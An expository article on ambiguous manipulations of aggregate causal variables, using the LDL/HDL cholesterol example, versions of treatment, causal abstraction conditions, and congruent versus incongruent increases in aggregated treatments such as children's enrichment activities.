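# Ambiguous manipulations of macro-variables, and goals stated over them

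## Changing a variable that is made of other variables

Many of the quantities that people try to raise or lower are sums, averages or indices computed from finer quantities. Total cholesterol, for example, is the sum of several kinds of cholesterol in the blood. Different combinations of the finer quantities can give the same total, but they may have different, sometimes opposite, effects. An instruction to bring the total to a certain value doesn't specify which combination to bring about. In causal inference, this is called an ambiguous manipulation, a term the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines introduced in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004).

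In their example, researchers run an observational study, which records what happens to people without assigning them to anything. They conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend low-cholesterol diets. They don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL (low-density lipoprotein), which causes heart disease, and HDL (high-density lipoprotein), which prevents it. Different low-cholesterol diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so when researchers test these diets in experiments, the results differ considerably from diet to diet, although every diet lowers cholesterol.

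Spirtes and Scheines call the example hypothetical, but later papers have tended to drop that label. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) presents it as history, saying that some diet experiments found that higher total cholesterol lowered the risk of heart disease and others found that it raised the risk. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) still calls it a "commonly cited example". The example makes a logical point and is not evidence of how real diets and drugs affect patients. Spirtes and Scheines observe that accounts of causation differ over what exactly an intervention is, but all assume that when someone ideally sets exactly one variable, how they set it makes no difference to what follows. That assumption can fail for a variable like total cholesterol, however careful the experimenter.

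### Sums, parts and arrows

LDL and HDL are micro-variables here, the finer quantities from which one computes another variable. Total cholesterol is a macro-variable: the micro-variables fix its value, but its value does not fix theirs. Any particular setting of the micro-variables that yields a stated total is a realisation of that total. In milligrams per decilitre of blood, LDL at 130 with HDL at 50 is one realisation of a total of 180, and LDL at 110 with HDL at 70 is another. (Real total cholesterol has a third component, very-low-density lipoprotein, which the example ignores.)

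Replacing LDL and HDL with total cholesterol loses information, because nobody can work out the two levels from the total alone. Other changes of variables lose nothing. Spirtes's later paper, *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, gives the example of replacing height and weight with height plus weight and height minus weight. The new variables are awkward, but anyone who knows them can calculate height and weight.

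In a causal graph, an arrow runs from one variable to another when the first directly causes the second, relative to the variables in the graph. Spirtes and Scheines draw ordinary arrows for the effects of LDL and HDL on heart disease. When they add total cholesterol, they connect LDL and HDL to it with bold arrows, which mark definitional links rather than causes, because total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL.

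A definitional link differs from a causal one in two ways. First, in Spirtes's models a cause always comes before its effect, whereas a sum takes its value at the same moment as its parts, so he treats the sum as a re-description of the parts. Second, a definitional link can't be broken. A mechanic can cut a car's accelerator cable so that pressing the pedal no longer moves the car, but nobody can raise LDL, leave HDL alone and keep their sum unchanged. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) gives the example of setting LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180 all at once, which is impossible because 120 and 70 add up to 190. The paper compares this case with weight in pounds and weight in kilograms, which always change together although neither causes the other.

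It is often sensible to drop the total and work with the parts, but macro-variables can be more practical. A litre of gas holds around 10²² molecules, so nobody predicts how heating will change its pressure by tracking each molecule; they use temperature instead. The parts are also sometimes harder to measure than the whole. Beckers and colleagues note that laboratories find it very difficult to measure LDL directly, so they estimate it from total cholesterol, HDL and triglycerides, another fat in the blood.

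### Setting a variable from outside

Causal claims matter to policy because they bear on what happens when somebody intervenes. A falling barometer goes with storms, but pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain. Causal modellers express this difference with the idea of an intervention, written do(X = x), which sets X to the value x from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) sets out the philosopher James Woodward's three conditions on an ideal intervention on X for learning its effect on an outcome Y. The intervention must break X's dependence on its other causes. It must not affect Y except through X. And it must be statistically independent of anything else that influences Y by a path that bypasses X. Random assignment in a trial is the familiar way to meet the last condition, because a coin toss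 has no connection with whether a patient smokes.

For a patient whose LDL is 130 and whose HDL is 50, do(total cholesterol = 160) is still ambiguous. The natural reading is "change the total and leave everything else alone", but LDL and HDL cannot both stay fixed while their sum falls by 20. If HDL stays fixed, LDL has to fall to 110. If LDL stays fixed, HDL has to fall to 30, which in the example is the harmful direction. If the difference between them stays fixed, LDL falls to 120 and HDL to 40. Spirtes suggests it would not be surprising if one drug acted on LDL while another acted on the total and left the difference unchanged. His more abstract version uses two yes-or-no variables and a third that records whether they differ. Changing the third requires flipping one of the other two, and the case is so symmetrical that there is no reason to pick either.

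Ordinary speech doesn't separate the intervention, the realisation and the means. The intervention is an operation in a model that fixes the value of X. The realisation is the resulting setting of the micro-variables. The means is the diet, drug or law that somebody uses to bring the realisation about. Two drugs may lead to the same realisation, and one diet may lead to different realisations in different patients. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, stress that a causal model does not by itself settle which actions in the world count as which interventions, and that modellers often leave this step implicit. They regard interventions as usually ambiguous, even ones that look precise. For example, if a variable records only whether a patient has had a particular cataract operation, setting it to "yes" covers operations by different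 surgeons, at different hours, with slightly different equipment.

An ambiguous manipulation does not always cause problems. The molecules of a gas can share the same total energy in countless ways, but how they share it hardly ever affects the gas's pressure. Spirtes and Scheines say that a manipulation has a determinate effect on an outcome when every realisation of the value leads to the same result for that outcome. In their cholesterol example, the effect on heart disease is not determinate. In the version where they assign probabilities, the same total cholesterol can go with a risk above or below that of the general population.

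### Two ways in which the means can matter

When two ways of changing X lead to different results, they may have produced different realisations of X, or one of them may have affected the outcome by a route that bypasses X. Writers on the subject have not always distinguished these two explanations.

The same change in a family's total spending can be realised in different ways. To cut its spending by £200 a month, a family can stop eating in restaurants or stop buying the father's blood-pressure tablets. Either cut has the same effect on the bank balance, but which one the family chooses matters a great deal for the father's health. This difference is due to the composition of the family's spending, not to anything outside it.

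Some ways of changing X also affect the outcome by a route that bypasses X. For example, somebody who sleeps badly might want a darker bedroom. Rubenstein and colleagues mention that one can put out a light by flipping the switch or by removing the bulb, and both have the same effect on the sleeper. Throwing the main breaker makes the room just as dark, but it also stops the fan, and on a hot night the sleeper may lie awake because of that. The breaker therefore affects sleep through heat as well as through darkness.

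Dong illustrates a bypass with obesity. Exercise and dieting can both reduce obesity, but exercise may also lower the risk of death in ways unrelated to obesity. Some epidemiologists and statisticians call such interventions "fat-handed" or "ham-handed" because they affect more than the variable they target. They violate Woodward's condition that an intervention on X affect the outcome only through X.

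The two explanations, different realisations of X and a path that bypasses X, are harder to tell apart when the graph includes the parts of X as well as X itself. A diet that lowers LDL protects the heart by a path from diet to LDL to heart disease, and total cholesterol is not on that path. Taken literally, Woodward's condition would therefore count every such diet as bypassing total cholesterol. Dong follows Woodward's later amendment, under which a path through the variables that make up X does not count as a path around it. In practice, one can tell the cases apart by listing the parts of X and comparing their values. If two ways of changing X leave every part at the same value and the outcome still differs, a bypass caused the difference. If the parts differ, the realisations differ, and there may be a bypass as well. For example, exercise that replaces fat with muscle changes what a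 person's weight consists of and also trains the heart.

The two problems also have different remedies. When there is a bypass, X can have a definite effect of its own, but that effect is hard to isolate. Dong suggests that a researcher could, in principle, estimate the side effect separately and subtract it, or measure a variable on the bypassing path and adjust for it. These corrections don't help when the realisations of X differ in their effects, because even an ideal intervention on X would be ambiguous. Holding LDL fixed while changing the total would remove the ambiguity only by turning the intervention into one on HDL. If the ambiguity is too great to tolerate, Dong advises treating the parts of X as the causes instead of X.

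The same contrast applies to giving instructions. You can rule out a bypass by adding a condition about its side effect, as in "darken the room, but keep the fan running." A condition about side effects does not rule out a bad realisation, such as lowering total cholesterol by lowering HDL, because lowering HDL is a way of lowering the total and not a side effect of doing so.

People can also respond differently to the same thing, which is a separate matter from both explanations. A drug may relieve one person's headache and not another's. Dong also counts this as a way for the effect of X to vary, but this variation comes from the patient and the circumstances, and it would remain if everyone received X in exactly the same form.

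### Goals stated over such variables

Variables of this kind are everywhere in public life:

- Body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and the weight may be fat or muscle.
- A rise in years of schooling may come from an apprenticeship, a university course or a class that a pupil has to repeat.
- Gross domestic product rises when a country builds hospitals and also when it rebuilds houses after a flood.

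Spirtes also wonders whether personality traits such as extraversion mix several underlying traits, and whether the brain regions that researchers construct from thousands of tiny measured areas combine parts with different functions.

People often set goals in these terms, such as getting cholesterol under 200, raising average schooling by a year, or growing the economy by 3 per cent. Each is a goal stated over X, meaning that its wording mentions only the value of X, or a change in it, and not how to reach it. Whoever receives such a goal must still choose a means, and in doing so they also choose a realisation, whether or not they notice. A patient could meet the cholesterol target by losing HDL.

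The wording of a goal doesn't show whether it is ambiguous in this way. "Lower your cholesterol" and "lower the temperature of the gas" have the same form, and the difference between them depends on facts about arteries and molecules that the person who sets the goal may not know. The researchers in the example don't know the relevant facts, because they have never heard of LDL and HDL. Variables also can't be sorted permanently into safe and unsafe ones. Dong points out that total cholesterol might be a poor variable for studying heart disease and a perfectly good one for some other condition, and the family's £200 was unambiguous enough for the bank's purposes. So whether "increase X" is a clear enough instruction to act on depends on the variable, the outcome and the means someone might actually use.

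## Testing whether the way a variable is set changes the result

One can test whether the way a macro-variable is set matters by fixing its value, listing the realisations of that value and comparing the outcome under each. Spirtes and Scheines do this for cholesterol and heart disease, using invented numbers in an example small enough to check by hand.

### One total, two risks

In the first example, LDL and HDL are each either low or high. Total cholesterol is low when both are low, high when both are high, and medium otherwise. HDL is high with probability .2 and LDL, independently, with probability .4. HDL causes an invented illness, Disease 1, and LDL causes another, Disease 2.

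| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Heart disease | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | .48 | .4 | .2 | .3 |
| high | low | medium | .12 | .1 | .9 | .3 |
| low | high | medium | .32 | .8 | .2 | .8 |
| high | high | high | .08 | .3 | .9 | .8 |

Multiplying the HDL and LDL shares gives the share of people with each combination of levels. For instance, .8 of people have low HDL and .6 have low LDL, so .8 × .6 = .48 have both. Weighting each combination's heart-disease risk by its share and adding the results gives the risk in the whole population, which is .192 + .012 + .256 + .024 = .484.

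Suppose researchers measure only the total. Among people with a medium total, they find a heart-disease risk of (.012 + .256) / (.12 + .32), or about .609. They can't assume that setting everybody's total to medium would produce the same risk. A person with a medium total has a risk of .1 if the high component is HDL and .8 if it is LDL, and the intervention has to produce one or the other. Compared with the population's risk of .484, setting the total to medium either cuts the risk by nearly four fifths or raises it by about two thirds.

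The figure of .609 is an average of .1 and .8, weighted by how common the two realisations are (12 people with high HDL for every 32 with high LDL). It would correctly predict the result of an intervention only if the intervention produced the two realisations in the same proportions, and there is no reason to expect a drug to do that. Dong adds that adjusting for confounders (common causes of a supposed cause and its effect) can't correct such a figure, because the error comes from the choice of variable.

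Whether setting total cholesterol is ambiguous also depends on the value. Low and high totals each have only one realisation here, so setting the total to either is unambiguous. The results are still a problem for anyone who recommends low-cholesterol diets. Everyone with a high total has a risk of .3 and everyone with a low total has a risk of .4. Going from high to low therefore raises the risk, because it removes HDL's protection along with LDL's harm. For someone with a medium total, going to low either raises the risk from .1 to .4 or lowers it from .8 to .4, depending on their mix of HDL and LDL.

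### Four answers to "what is the effect?"

Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways to answer someone who asks how setting total cholesterol to medium affects the risk of heart disease. They think that, with no further information, the most informative answer is the whole range of results, which here means a risk of .1 or .8. This range doesn't settle whether the change is an improvement, because one risk is below .484 and the other is above it. If the two risks had been .1 and .3, the questioner could have gone ahead without knowing anything about LDL and HDL.

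A Bayesian would put probabilities on the underlying variables and average. If w is the probability that the intervention produces the high-HDL realisation, the expected risk is .1w + .8(1 − w), or .8 − .7w. Setting w to 12/44, the proportion found in the population, gives the observational figure of .609. Setting it to .5 gives .45, slightly lower than the population's risk. The two risks are equal when w is about .45, so two forecasters who put w at .4 and .5 would give opposite advice. The average is only as reliable as the evidence for w, and someone who has never heard of LDL and HDL can have no evidence for it.

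"Can't tell" is also a correct reply, though it leaves out that the risk must be one of two known numbers.

Spirtes and Scheines warn against replying with a single figure, such as .1, without indicating that it is one of several possible results. A randomised clinical trial gives this kind of reply. Suppose one trial sets people's total cholesterol to medium with a pill that raises HDL and lowers LDL, and another does so with a pill that has the opposite effects. Both trials are sound and assign patients at random, but the first gives .1 and the second .8. The investigators could not tell from their own trial that their figure depended on the pill. Dong similarly imagines a diet trial in which patients with a medium total develop heart disease 20 per cent less often than those with a high total. He denies that the 20 per cent is the effect of total cholesterol, even with no confounding and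 no random error.

Economists face the same difficulty when they can't run a trial and look for an instrument instead. An instrument is something that shifts the treatment and affects the outcome only through it, as a change in the school-leaving age might shift years of education. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) argues that the usual justifications for instruments overlook treatments that are aggregates, such as education, GDP or calorie intake. The effect of an aggregate is generally ambiguous because it depends on how an intervention changes the components. An instrument can therefore meet the usual requirements and still give an estimate of only one of many possible effects.

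### When the manipulation is ambiguous and the effect is not

Spirtes and Scheines's second example changes only the risks of heart disease, so that HDL no longer protects against it. The risk is now .1 when both kinds of cholesterol are low, .3 when only one is high, and .8 when both are high.

An instruction to set the total to medium is as ambiguous as before, since it still doesn't specify which kind should be high. But the risk of heart disease is .3 whichever kind is high, so the effect on heart disease is determinate. The observational figure is no longer a problem either. People with a medium total have a risk of .3 whatever the mix of the two realisations among them, so researchers who measure only the total can correctly predict the effect of setting it to medium.

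Two pills that produce the same medium total cholesterol, one by raising HDL and the other by raising LDL, are interchangeable only with respect to heart disease. The HDL pill gives a .9 risk of Disease 1 and a .3 risk of Disease 2, while the LDL pill gives risks of .2 and .8. A cardiologist concerned only with heart disease could prescribe either pill, but the patient should want to know which one, because the HDL pill will probably cause Disease 1 and the LDL pill Disease 2.

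The test therefore has to specify an outcome, and a pass for one outcome doesn't guarantee a pass for another. Temperature is enough to predict the pressure of a gas, but Woodward points out in *Downward Causation and Levels* that explaining the gas's specific heat, the heat needed to warm it by a degree, requires quantum mechanics. He thinks that whether one can neglect the fine detail is an empirical question for each outcome, even when the new outcome looks very similar to the old one.

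### The general condition and its other names

In general terms, let f be the rule that computes X from its micro-variables M. Setting X to x has a determinate effect on an outcome Y when

P(Y | do(M = m)) = P(Y | do(M = m′)) for all m and m′ such that f(m) = f(m′) = x.

This makes the earlier definition of a determinate effect precise by specifying that the results that have to match are probability distributions. The first cholesterol example fails this condition because the probabilities .1 and .8 differ. Epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers all use versions of the condition under different names, and some versions are more demanding than others.

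Epidemiologists call the different forms in which the same nominal treatment can be given "versions of treatment". In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) use the example of surgery that any of three surgeons might perform. They write Y(a, k) for the outcome a person would have under treatment a in version k, and require that Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every person and every pair of versions, a condition VanderWeele had named treatment variation irrelevance in 2009. He and Hernan note that researchers tend to mention this assumption only in observational studies, although interpreting randomised trials also depends on it.

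Their condition is stricter than the one Spirtes and Scheines use because it applies to each person. In the second cholesterol example, 30 people in every 100 get heart disease under either realisation, but they need not be the same 30. High HDL might harm one group and high LDL another. A health minister who cares about the number of cases would have no reason to prefer either realisation, but a patient who knew which group she was in would. Later, VanderWeele (2018), in the eAppendix for *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, allowed each person to have either a unique value of the outcome or a unique distribution of values. He also stated the condition relative to the outcome, the exposure, the value to which the exposure is set, and the population.

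In computer science, the abstract invariance condition governs when a simple causal model can stand in for a detailed one. Xia and Bareinboim explain informally in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* that two fine-grained values may not share a coarse value if their downstream effects differ. Their formal definition requires the effects to agree for every setting of the background factors that the model leaves unexplained, so it is as strict about individuals as the epidemiologists' condition. It also covers all the variables in the model at once. In the second example, total cholesterol would meet the condition in a model with heart disease as its only outcome, provided the two realisations affected the same people, but it would fail if Disease 1 were added.

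Their main example is about insurance, with two cheap plans and one expensive plan. Claims succeed with probability .9 under one cheap plan and .1 under the other, so "buy a cheap plan" is an ambiguous instruction. One company sells the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one, and its competitor does the reverse. These figures imply that customers with cheap plans have 74 per cent of their claims approved at the first company and 26 per cent at the second. An analyst whose records list plans only as "cheap" or "expensive" would see this gap and could suspect that "cheap" covers two different things. In real life, she would also have to ask whether the companies treat claims differently for some other reason.

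Such hints are useful because checking the condition directly requires the true detailed model, which researchers rarely have. Xia and Bareinboim expect the condition to fail often when people compress data without thinking about causes, and they propose "projected abstractions", which allow causal reasoning even when it fails.

Woodward calls the condition conditional irrelevance, which he introduced in *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018). The micro-variables are irrelevant to an outcome, conditional on the macro-variable, if changing them makes no further difference to the outcome once an intervention has fixed the macro-variable's value. Woodward also requires that the micro-variables and the macro-variable each affect the outcome when the other is not held fixed. Without this requirement, total cholesterol would trivially meet the condition for any outcome that cholesterol doesn't affect, such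 as the weather.

Woodward also accepts less than perfect agreement. The condition might hold for almost all realisations, or for those likely to occur in practice, or the differences between realisations might account for only a little of the variation in the outcome. He concedes that each relaxation reintroduces some ambiguity. In later comments, *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), he gives the flow of liquids as an example. The equations of fluid flow work without a description of the molecules, except that they need values for a few quantities that depend on the molecules, such as viscosity.

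All of these conditions test a macro-variable that is already given. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) instead constructs one by grouping micro-states that have the same effect on the outcome and making each class a value of the new variable. It then doesn't matter which micro-state in a class is used to set the variable. In the first cholesterol example, the four combinations of HDL and LDL have four different risks of heart disease, so each forms its own class and no summary is possible. In the second, there are three classes, with risks of .1, .3 and .8, which correspond exactly to low, medium and high total cholesterol. If the outcome also includes Disease 1, the medium class splits in two and total cholesterol is no longer adequate.

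Chalupka and colleagues tested their method on simulated neurons that responded to bars in 10,000 generated images. Each image contained a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. Their algorithm grouped the images by the responses they caused rather than by how they looked, and recovered the four kinds without being given any information about bars. They acknowledge that the test was favourable, because they had to know the answer beforehand to design such a well-balanced set of images.

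### Coincidence, or a response to the total itself

Spirtes and Scheines made the two middle risks in the second cholesterol example equal. Should we expect to find such a match in nature?

The Causal Faithfulness Principle, a common assumption in causal inference, implies that HDL and LDL do not have equal effects on heart disease. It holds that every independence in the data follows from the arrows of the causal graph, and that none results from numbers that happen to match or cancel. If the two effects were equal, heart disease would be independent of HDL and LDL among people with the same total cholesterol. The arrows from HDL and LDL to heart disease don't imply this independence, so Faithfulness rules it out. So anyone who assumes Faithfulness also assumes that total cholesterol has no determinate effect on heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines had to modify the principle to allow their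 own example.

One defence of Faithfulness is that, in many families of models, the parameter values that violate it have measure zero. Roughly, if you pick two numbers at random from a continuous range, the chance that they are equal is zero. In the cholesterol case, this argument assumes that LDL and HDL each have their own number, picked in this way. Whether they do depends on how the outcome comes about.

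A linear version makes this easier to see. Suppose that each extra unit of LDL adds a to the outcome and each extra unit of HDL adds b. If the total is T, then HDL is T − LDL, and the combined contribution is

a × LDL + b × (T − LDL) = b × T + (a − b) × LDL.

The total determines the outcome only if a = b, which makes the last term zero. Eberhardt (2019) states the same condition for cholesterol, saying that one could safely add LDL and HDL and treat the sum as a cause if both had the same effect on heart disease. But LDL and HDL do different things in the body, so a match between a and b would be a coincidence. It would probably also be fragile, because a match that depended on the diet or age of the patients in one study could disappear in the next.

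The way a variable is set doesn't always change the result. A tonne of bricks and a tonne of wool on the same lorry strain a bridge equally because the strain depends on weight, so a tonne has a single effect whatever the material. A lorry driver told to keep the load under ten tonnes doesn't need to ask what the load is made of.

*Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023) describes a case where physics gives a complete answer. Several masses joined by springs each receive random pushes from outside. The motion of an individual mass depends on which masses get pushed and when, and predicting it means solving equations for all of them together. But the final horizontal speed of the system's centre of mass depends only on the sum of the horizontal pushes over time. The springs don't affect it because each one pulls equally and oppositely on the two masses it joins. Someone who wants a particular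 final speed for the centre of mass can therefore state the goal as a total horizontal push, without specifying which masses get pushed or when.

A reason to think that the way a variable is set doesn't matter may hold for one outcome but not for another. Where a lorry is parked on a bridge makes no difference to the total weight on the two piers, but the deck bends far more when the lorry is in the middle of the span than when it is directly above a pier. In the system of springs, the sum of the pushes doesn't determine whether one of the springs will break.

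The measure-zero argument also applies only to exact equality, which few decisions require. If LDL and HDL had separate effects, and the two middle risks were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, they would be within .05 of each other about one time in ten. So a total can be good enough by luck, but without a reason to expect the outcome to depend on the total, the only way to find out whether it is good enough is to compare realisations.

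### What researchers may conclude without seeing the parts

So far we have assumed that the risks for each combination of LDL and HDL are known. Researchers who don't know that LDL and HDL exist could measure only total cholesterol, heart disease, Disease 1 and Disease 2. Spirtes and Scheines ask which causal conclusions such researchers could reliably draw from large samples, allowing for hidden common causes. These researchers assume Faithfulness, modified as above, and the Causal Markov Principle, which says that once you know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can tell you more about it.

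The next table gives their verdicts for all twelve ordered pairs of variables and groups pairs that behave alike on one line. "None" means that changing the first variable has no effect on the second.

| Effect of … on … | Example 1, ambiguity ruled out | Example 1, ambiguity allowed | Example 2, ambiguity ruled out | Example 2, ambiguity allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease 1 on Disease 2, and the reverse | none | none | none | none |
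| Disease 1 or Disease 2 on heart disease or the total | can't tell | can't tell | can't tell | can't tell |
| Total on Disease 1 or Disease 2 | none | can't tell | none | can't tell |
| Total on heart disease | can't tell | can't tell | same as the observed risk | same as the observed risk |
| Heart disease on Disease 1 or Disease 2 | none | can't tell | none | none |
| Heart disease on the total | can't tell | can't tell | none | none |

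In the first example, the researchers get six definite answers out of twelve if they rule out ambiguity, and two if they allow for it. In the second, the number of definite answers drops from eight to six.

Some of the conclusions that the cautious researchers give up are false. One is that the total has no effect on Disease 1. The two invented diseases are unrelated to each other, but both are related to the total. If the total caused Disease 1, anything related to the total, including Disease 2, would also be related to Disease 1. Disease 2 isn't, so less cautious researchers conclude that the total doesn't cause Disease 1. This reasoning is sound for an ordinary variable. But total cholesterol is a sum, and a pill that raises someone's total from low to medium by raising HDL will raise their risk of Disease 1 from .2 to .9, so the correct answer is "can't tell" rather than "none."

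The line for heart disease and the two invented diseases changes for a related reason. In the first example, heart disease is related to both invented diseases, just as the total is. The data don't show which of the measured variables is a sum, so the researchers have to be as careful about heart disease as about the total, even though heart disease isn't a sum.

In the second example the data contain more information. The risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so among people with the same total, heart disease is unrelated to Disease 1. This extra independence lets the researchers infer that heart disease is an effect of total cholesterol, and that the observed risks of .1, .3 and .8 are the risks that would result from setting the total to low, medium or high. They reach this conclusion without assuming that manipulations are unambiguous or measuring LDL or HDL.

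Spirtes and Scheines found that existing search algorithms still gave correct output for both examples if one reinterpreted it using a few simple rules that weaken the conclusions slightly. But if Disease 1 and Disease 2 are related and become independent once researchers account for a third measured variable, no simple reinterpretation is both reliable and informative about cases where the total does have a determinate effect. In every such case that Spirtes and Scheines had examined, the data showed that the algorithm was unreliable, so one could program it to return "can't tell". They had no general result on when the data would reveal this. They also left open whether any practical algorithm could be both correct and informative without assuming that manipulations are unambiguous, and how large a sample it would need.

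## Increases in a total: which parts rise and which fall

Most of the examples so far set total cholesterol to a particular level, such as medium. Goals are more often stated as changes, such as losing five kilos, adding a year of schooling, or giving the children more to do after school. An instruction to raise a total by one unit fixes only the sum of the changes in its parts. One part may rise by one unit while the others stay the same, several parts may share the rise, or one may rise by two units while another falls by one.

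### One more unit of cholesterol

Jørgensen and colleagues use a version of the cholesterol example in which the arithmetic is very simple. LDL and HDL vary independently from person to person, each with an average of 0 and the same spread. Heart disease is a score, and its mean for someone with given levels is

2 × LDL − HDL.

Each unit of LDL therefore adds 2 to the score, and each unit of HDL takes 1 away. The model is deliberately unrealistic, since it allows negative levels and treats heart disease as a matter of degree. But a given change in LDL or HDL has the same effect wherever a patient starts, so one can study "raise the total by 1" without specifying the starting levels.

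If LDL supplies the whole rise, the score goes up by 2. If HDL supplies it, the score goes down by 1. For the cases in between, let a now stand for LDL's share of the rise, so that HDL's share is 1 − a. The score then changes by

2a − (1 − a) = 3a − 1.

| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | LDL's share, a | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | +2 |
| +1/2 | +1/2 | +1 | 1/2 | +0.5 |
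| +1/3 | +2/3 | +1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| +2 | −1 | +1 | 2 | +5 |
| −1 | +2 | +1 | −1 | −4 |

If neither part falls, a lies between 0 and 1 and the effect lies between −1 and +2. Someone who knows this still can't tell whether a rise in the total is good or bad, but does know the worst that can happen.

If one part can fall while the other rises, that limit disappears. Raising LDL by 2 and lowering HDL by 1 also raises the total by 1, and it adds 5 to the score. Raising LDL by 10 and lowering HDL by 9 adds 29. The model allows this to continue indefinitely, but a real patient can't lose more HDL than they have. For a patient who starts with 50 units of HDL, the most harmful way to raise the total by 1 is to lose all 50 and gain 51 of LDL, which adds 152 to the score.

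The effects get so large because replacing a unit of HDL with a unit of LDL adds 3 to the score without changing the total. Any one-unit rise in the total can be described as a one-unit rise in HDL alone, which changes the score by −1, plus *a* replacements, each of which adds 3. The goal allows the total to rise by only one unit, but it doesn't limit the number of replacements, because they don't change the total.

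### Where the observed slope comes from

Researchers who measure only the total and the score would find that people whose total is one unit higher score half a unit higher on average. This equals the effect of a rise that LDL and HDL share equally, because the two vary independently and by the same amount. A person whose total is one unit above average therefore has, on average, half a unit extra of each. The slope in the data is again 3a − 1, where a is now LDL's share of the variance in the total.

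That share depends on the population. If the variance of LDL (the average squared distance from its mean) were four times that of HDL, LDL would account for four fifths of a difference in the total and the slope would be 1.4. If HDL had twice the variance of LDL, LDL would account for one third and the slope would be 0, so researchers would find no trend between total cholesterol and heart disease. The effect of LDL on the heart is the same in all three populations, and so is the effect of HDL.

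Jørgensen and colleagues then suppose that somebody raises LDL by 1 and leaves HDL alone. A causal model containing only the total and heart disease, fitted to the observed data, predicts that the score will rise by 0.5, but it rises by 2. The experimenters can see that the prediction has failed even if they don't know about LDL or HDL.

Jørgensen and colleagues call it circular to defend the model by saying that the experiment was not a proper intervention on the total because it also disturbed the usual relation between the total and heart disease. By that standard, only actions that shift LDL and HDL equally would count as interventions, since only those leave the relation as it was. An action would count only when its result agreed with the model, so no experiment could count against the model.

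### Increases that only add, and increases that swap

Economists often build a treatment variable by adding up others. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes congruent from incongruent comparisons of such sums. Its running example is the number of enrichment activities a child does out of homework, music and sports. A child who does homework and music has one more activity than a child who does only homework, and this comparison is congruent because one part is a unit higher and the others are the same. The first child also has one more activity than a child who does only sports, but that comparison is incongruent because sports is lower while homework and music are higher.

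When the parts come in whole units, every one-unit increase in the total either is congruent or lowers at least one part. In the cholesterol model, congruent increases produce the effects of +2 and −1, and an incongruent increase produces the effect of +5.

Incongruent increases can make a total look harmful even when every part of it is good. Suppose that sports adds 5 points to a child's score for social skills, and that homework and music add 1 point each, whatever else the child does. A child who gives up sports for homework and music goes from one activity to two, but the points those activities add fall from 5 to 2.

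This change consists of two steps. Replacing sports with homework loses 4 points, and then adding music gains 1. Caetano and colleagues prove that every incongruent increase splits into one congruent step and a chain of one-for-one swaps, and that each swap is the difference between two congruent steps. Here, adding homework to sports adds 1 point and adding sports to homework adds 5, so replacing sports with homework gives 1 − 5 = −4. Because the benefit of sports is subtracted, an average of purely beneficial effects can be negative.

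Random assignment does not prevent this mistake, just as it did not with the two cholesterol pills. If a trial assigned some children at random to sports alone and the rest to homework and music, the children with two activities would score 3 points lower on average. A headteacher who concluded that a second activity lowers a child's score by 3 points might start cutting activities, and every cut would make some child worse off.

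### When a comparison has to include swaps

In real data, children with the same total do different activities, and researchers compare the average outcome of all children with two activities with that of all children with one. These averages don't determine which children to compare with each other. Suppose that the one-activity children divide equally among homework, music and sports, and the two-activity children divide equally among the three possible pairs. One can then match every child congruently or every child incongruently, and both matchings give the same overall difference. A researcher can justifiably interpret such a difference as an average of congruent steps.

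It isn't always possible to match every child with a congruent partner. In an example from Caetano and colleagues, 80 per cent of the one-activity children do only homework, and 80 per cent of the two-activity children do music and sports. Only 20 per cent of the two-activity children do any homework, so most of the homework children can't have a congruent partner, and at least 60 per cent of all matches have to be incongruent.

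If the average amount of any part is lower at a higher total, some of the comparisons must be incongruent, because congruent steps never lower a part and so no mixture of them can lower its average. Anyone with figures for the parts can check for this without estimating any effects.

The share of comparisons that are congruent also falls quickly as the number of parts grows. With three yes-or-no activities, 12 of the 15 possible comparisons between one total and the next are congruent. With five activities, 80 of 210 are, and with ten, only about 3 per cent are. Totals such as "crime", "education" and "spending" usually have far more than ten parts.

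The comparison can be incongruent even if no individual swaps one activity for another. Suppose some children would do homework if they had one activity and homework and music if they had two, while others would do sports if they had one and sports and music if they had two. If all the children in the first group happen to have one activity and all those in the second have two, the comparison is of children who do homework with children who do sports and music, and the resulting figure describes a switch that no child made or would make.

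### Half an hour more of enrichment

Caetano and colleagues tested how much this matters with time diaries from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. Two of them, with Eric Nielsen, had earlier used the same source and found that more enrichment harmed children's noncognitive skills. For the new analysis, they took 214 children of low socio-economic status in 2019 and added up each child's weekly hours of lessons, structured sports, volunteering, and before- and after-school programmes, rounding each to the nearest half-hour. The outcome was an index of socio-emotional and behavioural ratings, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

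They compared simple averages, without adjusting for anything else about the children, and make no claim about what enrichment does to a child. They wanted to find out to what extent the comparisons between totals consist of swaps, so for each step up in the total they calculated the smallest weight that incongruent comparisons could have.

| Step up in weekly total | Activities whose average fell | Least possible weight on incongruent comparisons |
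|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 hours | none | 0% |
| 0.5 to 1 hour | none | 0% |
| 1 to 1.5 hours | lessons | 37.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 hours | lessons | 33.75% |
| 2 to 2.5 hours | sports, volunteering | 40% |
| 2.5 to 3 hours | all except lessons | 100% |

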